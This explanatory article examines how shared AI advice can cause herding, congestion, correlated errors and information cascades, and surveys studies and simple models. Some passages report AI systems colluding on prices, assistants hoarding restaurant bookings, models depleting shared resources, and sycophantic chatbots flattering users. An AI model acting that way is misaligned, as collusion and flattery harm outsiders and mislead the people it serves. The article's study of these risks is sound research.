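# Collective outcomes when many people consult AI advisers: herding, coordination and the capture of institutions

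## What changes when a whole population takes advice from a few AI systems?

The collective effects of AI advice arise when many people take recommendations from the same few AI systems and their choices affect one another. These effects can be good or bad, and they can appear even when every recommendation is sound. Researchers look for them mostly in traffic, financial markets, elections and public offices.

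When a driver asks a chatbot for the fastest way to work, it might suggest a side road that few people use. The tip helps if only that driver follows it, but if every driver on the route gets the same tip and follows it, the side road fills up and the tip no longer helps anyone.

Suppose 100 drivers make the trip each morning. The main road takes 30 minutes however many cars are on it. The side road takes 10 minutes, plus half a minute for every driver who uses it.

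| Drivers on the side road | Time on the side road | Average trip, all 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 min | 29.8 min |
| 20 | 20 min | 28 min |
| 40 | 30 min | 30 min |
| 100 | 60 min | 60 min |

In the last row, everyone takes twice as long as they would have on the main road. Each driver still got a true answer, because the side road was quiet when they asked.

Economists call this a *congestion game*, where a choice becomes worse as more people make it. With 40 drivers on the side road, both routes take 30 minutes and no driver can save time by switching. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be a poor result. If only 20 drivers took the side road, they would get to work ten minutes sooner and nobody else would arrive later. In a *coordination game*, by contrast, people gain by making matching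 choices, as when everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road.

Research on these questions covers two kinds of AI system, and the difference between them matters a great deal when interpreting a result. An *AI adviser* recommends a choice to a person, who decides whether to follow it, as when a chatbot suggests a side road to a driver. An *AI agent* makes and carries out the choice itself, like a self-driving car that takes the side road while its passenger sleeps. *Uptake* is the share of people who act on the advice they receive. If 100 drivers are advised to take the side road and 40 do, uptake is 40%.

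Commercial products already combine the roles of adviser and agent. OpenAI sells agents named dots, which run without prompting and browse websites on their own cloud computer, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A dot can also pay for things, though the user confirms every payment. A dot that finds a flight and waits for approval is therefore an adviser on the purchase, but it has already acted as an agent by browsing and choosing which flight to show the user.

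*Herding* means that people make the same choice because of a shared signal or each other's behaviour, rather than because their own evidence agrees. A thousand savers who buy the same share are herding if they bought it because one chatbot named it, but not if each of them read the company's accounts and came to like it. *Institutional capture* means that an institution comes to serve a narrow interest, or a source of advice, instead of those it is meant to serve. For example, the members of a residents' association might all ask one chatbot how to vote, and the association would end up with whatever rules the chatbot tended to recommend.

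### Three conditions

A collective effect requires that people get similar advice, that they act on it, and that each person's result depends on what the others do or on an institution they share. Removing any one of these conditions removes most of the effect, as the road example shows.

Suppose the district has five side roads like the first, and the chatbot spreads its suggestions evenly over them. All 100 drivers still follow the advice, but they no longer all get the same suggestion. With 20 drivers on each road, everybody gets to work in 20 minutes instead of 60.

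Even when everyone gets the same advice, the outcome depends on how many people follow it. If all 100 drivers hear about the same side road but only 20 take it, the average trip falls from 30 minutes to 28. The average rises above 30 minutes only when more than 40 drivers take the side road.

The effect of one person's mistake can depend on how many others make the same one, which is easy to overlook. If a chatbot gives a million people the same wrong boiling time for an egg, each of them eats a bad egg, but nobody's egg is worse because others got the same advice. The total harm may be large, but it is one person's harm multiplied by a million, and a test with a single egg would have caught the error. In an election, one voter's mistake tends to be offset by other voters' different mistakes, but if they all make the same one, it can decide the result, which also affects people who never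 consulted a chatbot.

The conditions have exceptions. Chatbots could help 100,000 people write 100,000 different objections to a planning office, and the staff would still have to read them all. The advice those people received would only need to share the suggestion to object. In a coordination game, differences in advice can themselves cause harm. Drivers benefit if a shared adviser tells them all to keep left, but will crash if two advisers disagree about which side to use.

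### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The phrase "our collective" users might cover several products, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman gave the same number for ChatGPT on stage. Mediasat reports that the weekly figure given at a briefing on 2 December was still above 1.2 billion, and that more than 100 million people were paying.

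Many of those people never ask for a recommendation; they want some code fixed or a letter translated. OpenAI claims that people use ChatGPT to decide what to buy, where to go and which option to choose, but it said this while arguing for advertising in the product, so the claim is weak evidence of how often they do.

When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that it had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as much time in it as in all other AI apps combined. If the company's figures are even roughly right, a change to this one product can alter what most chatbot users hear within a few days.

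The most useful recent survey on this covers investing. On 24 July 2026, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It published the results as *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and two-thirds of respondents expected to rely on it more over the coming year. More respondents trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%).

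The figure most relevant to uptake is the 38% who thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on what an AI tool produced. This is a belief about what is acceptable, and the FCA did not measure what anyone went on to buy. Almost three-quarters of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check the sources it cites. But 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, which might make some of them more willing to act on it.

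Other British surveys give quite different numbers. TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* reports a poll of 2,000 adults in which 11% of those under 45 sought financial advice from chatbots and 9% from human advisers. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* describes a market-research survey of 1,000 adults in which 55% had used AI platforms for financial guidance in the past year but only 10% turned to them first. Much of the difference probably comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as advice. Asking a chatbot once to explain an index fund is very different from treating it as an adviser. The City AM survey comes closest to measuring behaviour. It found that AI users invested about £2,350 each on average, but it doesn't show whether they bought what the chatbot suggested.

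### Why testing one user at a time misses the effect

A developer can test the road tip by putting the driver's question to the model and comparing the answer with current traffic. Repeating the test would not help, because every run assumes that the other 99 drivers stay where they are, so the answer gets the same mark in the first row of the table as in the last. To tell those rows apart, the developer would need to know how many other people are getting the same answer, how many of them will act on it, and how traffic slows as the road fills.

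Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticize developers for building and testing AI agents in isolation when the agents will soon be interacting with each other. They sort the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

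Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite sharing an objective. To test this, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and a second copy on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In 40 simulated road scenes, the specialised pair failed 31 times, typically by leaving the emergency vehicle no clear path, while untrained copies failed only twice. The experiment is small, the models are old, and the agents chose for themselves rather than advising people, but it shows how agents that might each drive well in their own country can fail when they have to coordinate.

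Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any case where agents with partly different aims end up with an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making any of the others worse off. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little flexibility, but if everyone's assistant does this, nobody can book a table. The paper also cites GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

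By this definition, the crowded side road is a conflict. The drivers do not share one objective, since each wants a short trip for himself, and sending 80 of them back to the main road would leave all 100 better off. Even the equilibrium with 40 drivers on the side road is a conflict, because moving 20 of them to the main road would help some drivers and hurt none.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, usually because it harms them. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in duopolies. Those algorithms set prices themselves, but an adviser could have a similar effect if two landlords asked the same chatbot what rent to charge and got the same high figure, without ever speaking to each other. Hammond and colleagues also point out that AI agents'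 actions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and a shared adviser is such a cause.

More capable models will not necessarily solve these problems. The report predicts that miscoordination will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but warns that conflict and collusion may get worse. For example, a better route-finder discovers a quiet street sooner, but it does so for every driver who asks, so the street can still become congested. Even agents that faithfully serve their users can come into conflict when those users' interests diverge.

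Guidance for users tends to have the same limits as the tests. The FCA gives young investors five tips, including making the final decision themselves, checking the AI's sources and thinking long term. The tips are sensible, and investors who use their own judgement will presumably herd less. But none of them covers how many other people have just received the same suggestion. An investor can check a source and confirm that a claim about a company is true without learning how many others are about to buy its shares.

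### From agents to advised people

Much of the experimental evidence on collective effects concerns AI agents, because it is easier to run a hundred copies of a model than to recruit a hundred commuters. These results carry over to advised people only if people follow the advice. Agents act on their own recommendations, so uptake is always 100%. If a hundred agents all favour the side road, the result is the bottom row of the table, but a hundred people given the same recommendation could land in any row. Some will ignore it, some will ask a colleague, and some will remember yesterday's traffic jam.

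An experiment with AI agents is best read as an estimate of what would happen if everyone followed AI advice. That is often the worst case in a congestion game, but it may be the best case in a coordination game, because everyone makes the matching choice. The benefit would then be smaller if only some people followed the advice.

How much a finding about agents overstates the effect on people depends on both the product and the person. Someone who reads a chatbot's suggestion and then drives to work has many chances to do something else. A dot user who approves every payment without reading it has given up nearly all of those chances, so findings about agents would apply to that user almost unchanged.

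## How similar is the advice people get, and do they follow it?

In the road example, every driver who asked got the same tip. Real chatbots vary their answers between conversations, and people can choose among several chatbots. To find out how similar people's choices will be, researchers can ask one model the same question many times, ask different models, or look at what people do after asking. For example, a chatbot might suggest Lisbon to nine holidaymakers in ten. If its competitors suggest Lisbon too, switching chatbots won't help someone who wants a quiet holiday, but Lisbon will get crowded only if people follow the advice.

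*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies that put questions to models and don't include people receiving advice.

### Open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 questions with no single right answer, taken from real chatbot conversations, and repeated each question 50 times per model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI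 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Those scores are high partly because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, went back to the original answers and picked out pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with at least 61% of all same-question pairs. The models do converge, but a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two people received the same suggestion.

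Counting the ideas themselves is more informative. Among 2,150 of the original study's answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, 90% compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models did the same. Judging whether these rates are too high requires knowing how often people would choose the same image, which neither team measured. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

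In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on simpler tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from unrelated developers. They measured how far apart the answers were, so a higher number means more variety.

| Task | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
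| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, so a user judging one suggestion on its merits would not notice that others were getting similar ones. Part of the gap in variety between models and people came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for an object, the gap roughly halved (0.708 against 0.850). They also found that five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from unrelated companies, which suggests that switching brands adds little variety.

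Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed five model families from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Answers from the same model became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less similar on 14 of 21. Two people who use the same chatbot may therefore get more similar answers than before, and two who use different chatbots may get less similar ones.

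The second trend may not help much. Models differed most in wording, headings and how they opened and closed an answer, while the overall meaning of their answers became more similar. If two chatbots both recommend Lisbon, differences in wording won't send their users to different cities.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement between models is harmless when their advice is right and the people following it don't get in each other's way. A more telling measure is *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that models tend to make together. When errors are correlated, asking a second model adds little new information. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for correlated errors in the records of two public leaderboards that test models with multiple-choice questions (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

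Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

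Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. They make fewer mistakes overall, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be common to all of them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which AI models ranked real résumés and each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. No recruiter reviewed the rankings, so the models acted as agents rather than advisers. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because 20 careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unqualified people.

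The same problem affects the leaderboard results. The one-third baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting, but exam questions often have one that is more tempting than the others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so the reanalysis did not come from a rival group.

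Differences in question difficulty can make independent answers look like monoculture. Suppose two students each score 80% on an exam without copying from each other. If every question is equally hard, they will be both right or both wrong on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If half the questions are so easy that both students always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on the rest, they still score 80%, but their results match on 76% of the questions.

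Correcting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among their errors almost vanished, since any question the models all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether HELM's models err independently or are so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

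The right baseline depends on the question. Raw agreement between models is the right figure for estimating how many people will hear the same wrong answer, because an error that every model makes misleads their users whatever its cause. Judging what AI has changed requires knowing what those people would have believed without it. If they would have made the same mistake unaided, the advice has not made things worse.

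### Can models match or differ when it pays?

Models might give similar answers only because nobody has asked them to do otherwise. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* with 16 models and 301 people in the United States. The 12 questions asked for simple things, such as a city, a colour or a month, and each had three versions. One asked for any valid answer, one offered a reward for matching another participant's answer, and one offered a reward for giving a different answer. Each person saw only one version and could earn a one-dollar bonus. The models were told about the reward but received no money. Each model answered every version of every question 50 times, which gave 28,800 answers.

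The researchers then calculated how often two randomly drawn answers agreed.

| | Copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer will do | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Matching pays | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differing pays | 27% | 9% | 3.5% |

Models and people both adjusted their answers in the right direction. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers when any positive number was acceptable, and 78.8% when matching answers were rewarded. Rewarding matches makes the task a coordination game, in which the models' similarity helps them. Their similarity hurts them when different answers are rewarded, which makes the task a small congestion game.

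Strangers who want to give different answers can do quite well by choosing at random. If two people each pick a month this way, they will choose the same one only one time in 12. The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually looked for an obscure answer instead. That is sensible against most opponents, but a copy that reasons the same way can arrive at the same answer.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma 3 agreed with itself 92% to 93% of the time in all three versions, so the reward seemed to make no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from Google, agreed with itself 85% of the time when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Models that reason in writing before answering were generally better at differing. Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas based on the human participants. This made the models behave more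 like people, but they still did much worse than people when differing was rewarded. Having a model list many answers and draw one at random helped more.

This experiment doesn't show what people advised by AI would do, because the models chose for themselves and the people had no AI to consult. The top row of the table is probably the most relevant to advice. Someone who asks a chatbot where to go on holiday doesn't usually mention that many others are asking too, so nothing in the question prompts the model to vary its answers. In that row, even two different models agreed more than twice as often as two people did.

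### From similar advice to similar choices

A short calculation shows how much uptake matters. Suppose two people each have to decide whether to buy a certain share. Each follows an AI adviser with probability *u* and otherwise decides independently. Shared advice can make their choices alike only when both of them follow it, which happens with probability *u* × *u*. If the adviser recommends buying as often, on average, as people would buy on their own, then

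correlation between choices = *u*² × correlation between pieces of advice.

A correlation of 0 means one person's choice doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means they always choose alike. If half of people follow the advice and the advice is correlated at 0.8, the correlation between their choices is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. The condition about averages keeps the overall variation in choices the same whether or not people follow the advice. Without that condition, the formula needs further adjustment.

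People's own choices are rarely independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. The last column of this table covers the case in which their unaided choices already correlate at 0.2, for reasons unrelated to the advice.

| Uptake | Correlation if unaided choices are independent | Correlation if unaided choices correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
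| 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column is lower at 10% uptake than with no adviser. A little shared advice can make a population less uniform, because it draws some people away from whatever was influencing everyone else. In this example, choices become more alike than they were with no adviser only when uptake passes 40%. The benefit would shrink or vanish if the advice mostly repeated what people already thought.

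The formula also assumes that people decide separately when to follow the AI's advice. Suppose instead that everyone always follows the chatbot on tax and ignores it on holidays, and that half their questions concern each. Average uptake is still 50%, but the correlation in the middle column is now 0.8 for tax and 0 for holidays, which averages 0.4 instead of 0.2. Overall uptake can therefore be moderate even when nearly everyone does what the AI recommends on a particular subject.

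In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot over several sessions followed its advice slightly more from one session to the next. Two personalised versions started with their advice being followed less than the ordinary version's, though one of them caught up over time. Studies of a single session may therefore understate how much regular users rely on a chatbot.

### What people did with the advice

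Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, offers one test of whether models' errors spread to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 of the site's settled yes-or-no questions. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77.

That figure doesn't by itself establish that the models share a bias. Spiro subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 will have errors correlated at 0.75. The models were much more accurate than random guessers, so 0.75 isn't a proper baseline for them. Spiro's comparison figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research and not from these questions.

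To look for an effect on people's forecasts, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in. After adjusting for this, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

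This is weak evidence that advice doesn't spread errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, but used models that came out later, so a forecaster who asked ChatGPT that winter would have consulted a different model.

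Kaggle contests, in which programmers compete to solve the same data problem, provide a longer record. Many competitors now use AI coding assistants, which fall between advisers and agents because the assistant writes the code but a person decides what to submit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

The clearest change is in the "seed", a number programmers set so that a program's random steps come out the same each time. Almost any number will do, and 42 was already popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch estimates that about 42% of submissions that set a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The text of the code also became more alike, especially variable names and data-loading routines, but Burtch found no comparable narrowing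 in how contestants solved the problems. The pattern was the same among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and delegate the rest. A contestant tells the assistant which method to use but doesn't mention the seed, so the assistant uses its usual one. In the formula, uptake is then close to 100% for the seed and much lower for the method. This is plausible, but Burtch did not observe what contestants typed. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed. A saver who asks a chatbot to "just pick a fund" has delegated the choice that matters. Even on Kaggle, contests with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches on one of two measures.

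The most direct evidence on people who get AI advice comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. If chatbots tell everyone that they are right, advice should push people apart, the opposite of herding. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected that result.

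The experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. For each of ten decisions, participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or did not, and then chose. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with a chat than without one. A deliberately more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it did not move people's choices further apart.

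Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary version became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence was towards the truth. Matters of taste or values, such as how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer to check against. People felt more confident in those choices after talking to the chatbot, but they could have felt that way whether they had found a better reason or had all heard the same one.

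## Does a shared adviser make a crowd more accurate or less?

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study became more accurate after talking to a chatbot, but their opinions also became more alike. A group that pools its members' opinions, as in an election, a jury or a page of reviews, benefits when its members are more accurate but can suffer when they think alike, because their mistakes are less likely to cancel out.

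Suppose each person has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 92% of the time in a group of 11, and almost always in a group of 101.

Errors that occur together don't cancel. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives a standard formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth. If any two members' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of *n* opinions is as reliable as the average of

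*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely a result scatters. Averaging *n* independent opinions divides the variance by *n*. Correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, which undoes much of the benefit. As the group grows, its effective number of opinions approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
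|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |

At 0.2, the correlation in the earlier example with 50% uptake, a million people count as about five.

AI agents that vote have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. People's answers can also become less independent without AI. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites an experiment in which people who could see each other's predictions gave more correlated answers, and notes that this can make the crowd less accurate.

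The formula describes averages, such as the mean of many guesses at a price. For majority votes, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* points out, the effective number doesn't settle how much a group gains, because it matters how the correlation arises. Suppose a million people are each right 70% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.2. Five independent people of that quality would reach the right majority verdict 84% of the time, but the million could do much better or much worse:

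- On one question in five, everybody copies the same source, which is right 70% of the time. On the rest they judge independently, and the majority is almost certainly right. Overall, the majority is right 94% of the time.
- On every question, each person has a 45% chance of following a shared AI that is right 70% of the time. When the AI is wrong, only 39% of people get the answer right (70% of the other 55%), so the majority is wrong. Overall, it is right 70% of the time.

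In the second case, the tipping point comes when about 29% of people use the AI. Below that, people who work out the right answer for themselves outnumber everyone else even when the AI is wrong. Above it, the majority of a large crowd is exactly as accurate as the AI. At 45% uptake, replacing the AI with one that is right 90% of the time would raise the average person's accuracy from 70% to 79%. The majority would still be right only 90% of the time, whereas it would almost always be right if nobody used AI.

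This comparison overstates the accuracy of the unaided crowd, whose members would in practice share some misconceptions. If people are right only 45% of the time on some question, the majority of a large crowd voting independently will almost always be wrong about it. It would then be enough for just over 9% of them to follow the 90% accurate AI to make the majority right nine times in ten.

### When people can see earlier answers

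In those examples, nobody saw anyone else's answer before giving their own. Online, people usually see other answers first, which can start an *information cascade*, a sequence of choices in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow what is already public.

Imagine a news story that is equally likely to be true or false. Readers judge it one after another, and each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier readers' judgments but not the impressions behind them.

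The evidence is easiest to add up in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. An impression that is right 70% of the time adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the side it favours. Starting from an even chance, two independent impressions that agree give log-odds of 1.69, or a probability of 84%.

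1. The first reader has only her own impression, so she follows it. Everyone after her can infer what it was.
2. If the second reader's impression agrees with the first judgment, he follows both. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he is exactly undecided. Suppose he then goes with his own impression. His judgment reveals what he thought in either case.
3. If the first two judgments agree, the third reader faces public evidence of 1.69. Even if her own impression points the other way, the total is still 0.85 in their favour, so she follows them regardless.
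4. Her judgment therefore gives the fourth reader no new information. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two readers disagree, their judgments cancel and the third starts afresh. The first pair to agree starts a cascade. Each reader is right with probability 0.7, so both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The cascade is therefore right 0.49/0.58 = 84% of the time. On average, fewer than four readers reveal their private judgments, however many follow.

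### Adding an AI prediction that everyone sees

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI adviser to this model. The AI labels the story true or false with accuracy *a*, and every reader sees the same label. Each reader's own impression has accuracy *q*.

If *a* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, the label has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and an impression still has a weight of 0.85. The first reader therefore follows the label even when her own impression contradicts it. Her judgment reveals nothing about her impression, so the second reader has only the label and his own impression to go on. He follows the label too, and so does every reader after him. Lu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever *a* is at least *q*, and the crowd is then right exactly as often as the AI.

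| Reader | Right without AI | Right with the 80% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 70% | 80% |
| 3rd and 4th | 78% | 80% |
| 5th and 6th | 82% | 80% |
| Much later | 84% | 80% |

The first four readers all do better with the AI, the first by ten percentage points. Everyone from the fifth onward does worse because the early readers' choices no longer give them any evidence, and a test of single users would miss this loss.

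The comparison depends on what undecided readers do. If they toss a coin instead of following their own impression, a cascade without AI is right only 75% of the time. If they side with earlier readers, everyone copies the first reader and the cascade is right 70% of the time. Under either of these rules, the AI improves the crowd's accuracy as well as the individual's. Real impressions vary in strength, so exact ties are presumably rare, and none of the three rules is obviously the realistic one.

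A second comparison avoids ties. Suppose readers see the same 80% accurate AI but trust it slightly less than their own impressions. The first reader follows her impression. If it agrees with the label, the combined evidence immediately starts a cascade. If it disagrees, the next reader also follows his own impression, and two judgments in a row against the label are enough to start a cascade against it.

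| | Crowd right when the AI is right | Crowd right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers trust the AI more than themselves | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Readers trust themselves slightly more | 89% | 62% | 83% |

Readers who undervalue this AI reach a better collective answer, although the first reader is right less often. With *q* at 0.7, undervaluing it helps the group until the AI is right about 84.5% of the time. Above that accuracy, the group does better by following the AI from the start.

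The same formulas show that improving the AI can make the crowd less accurate. If readers know exactly how accurate the AI is, raising its accuracy from 69% to 71% leads them to trust it instead of themselves, and the crowd's accuracy drops from 80% to 71%.

Anyone who reads the record afterwards can also be misled. If a thousand people marked a story as true because they all followed the same label, an observer might count a thousand pieces of evidence when there is only one. Lu and colleagues show that the observer's unwarranted confidence keeps growing with the number of judgments, even though the extra judgments add no information.

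### How people weighed the AI

To see whether people behave this way, Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with AI advisers, in which 480 groups of 11 participants judged 40 news items in sequence. A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, participants saw the AI's prediction before forming an impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's unaided impressions about 51.5%.

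Ideal reasoners with those accuracies would treat the AI's prediction as worth about 18 impressions, and everyone would follow it. But participants who formed an impression first gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of their own view (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67) and as much weight as 3.5 earlier participants' judgments. The latter figure rose to 6.1 when participants saw the AI's prediction first. When the AI was wrong, participants who had seen its prediction were right well under half the time, compared with about 54% without AI.

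Participants varied widely around this average. About 46% trusted themselves much more than the AI, and about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. If someone from the 20% goes first, they can start a cascade alone, because later participants see a judgment that merely repeats the AI's.

It seems harsh of Lu and colleagues to describe this minority as over-weighting the AI, since an AI that is right 75% of the time deserves far more trust than an impression barely better than a coin toss. By their formula, a crowd with these accuracies would be right 75% of the time if everyone followed the AI and about 60% of the time if everyone slightly preferred their own view. People's caution probably made the group less accurate in this experiment, though it would help a crowd whose members know something the AI doesn't.

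The calibration is also limited to one set of news items and one pool of participants. Some groups went against the AI whether or not it was right, which suggests their impressions were correlated, contrary to the model's assumptions.

### When only some people use the AI

Everyone in that model knows that everyone else has seen the same prediction. More often, some people have asked a chatbot, others have not, and nobody can tell who did. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models financial analysts who decide in turn whether to recommend a share. A fixed proportion of them see the same AI prediction, and the others each have independent evidence. Later analysts see the earlier recommendations but can't tell which were based on the AI prediction.

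When analysts can consult the same AI, a run of six "buy" recommendations might reflect six separate investigations or one AI forecast repeated six times. Repetition makes runs more common, which encourages herding. But analysts who know that a run may be repetition will discount it and rely on their own evidence for longer, which delays herding.

If the AI is less accurate than independent evidence, its users soon start copying the public record, and its prediction never becomes known. Once more than half of analysts use the AI, wrong cascades become more likely than they would be without it. When fewer do, the effect again depends on how undecided analysts choose. If they follow their own evidence, any AI use makes wrong cascades more likely. If they choose at random, a small share of AI users makes wrong cascades less likely, because of the discounting.

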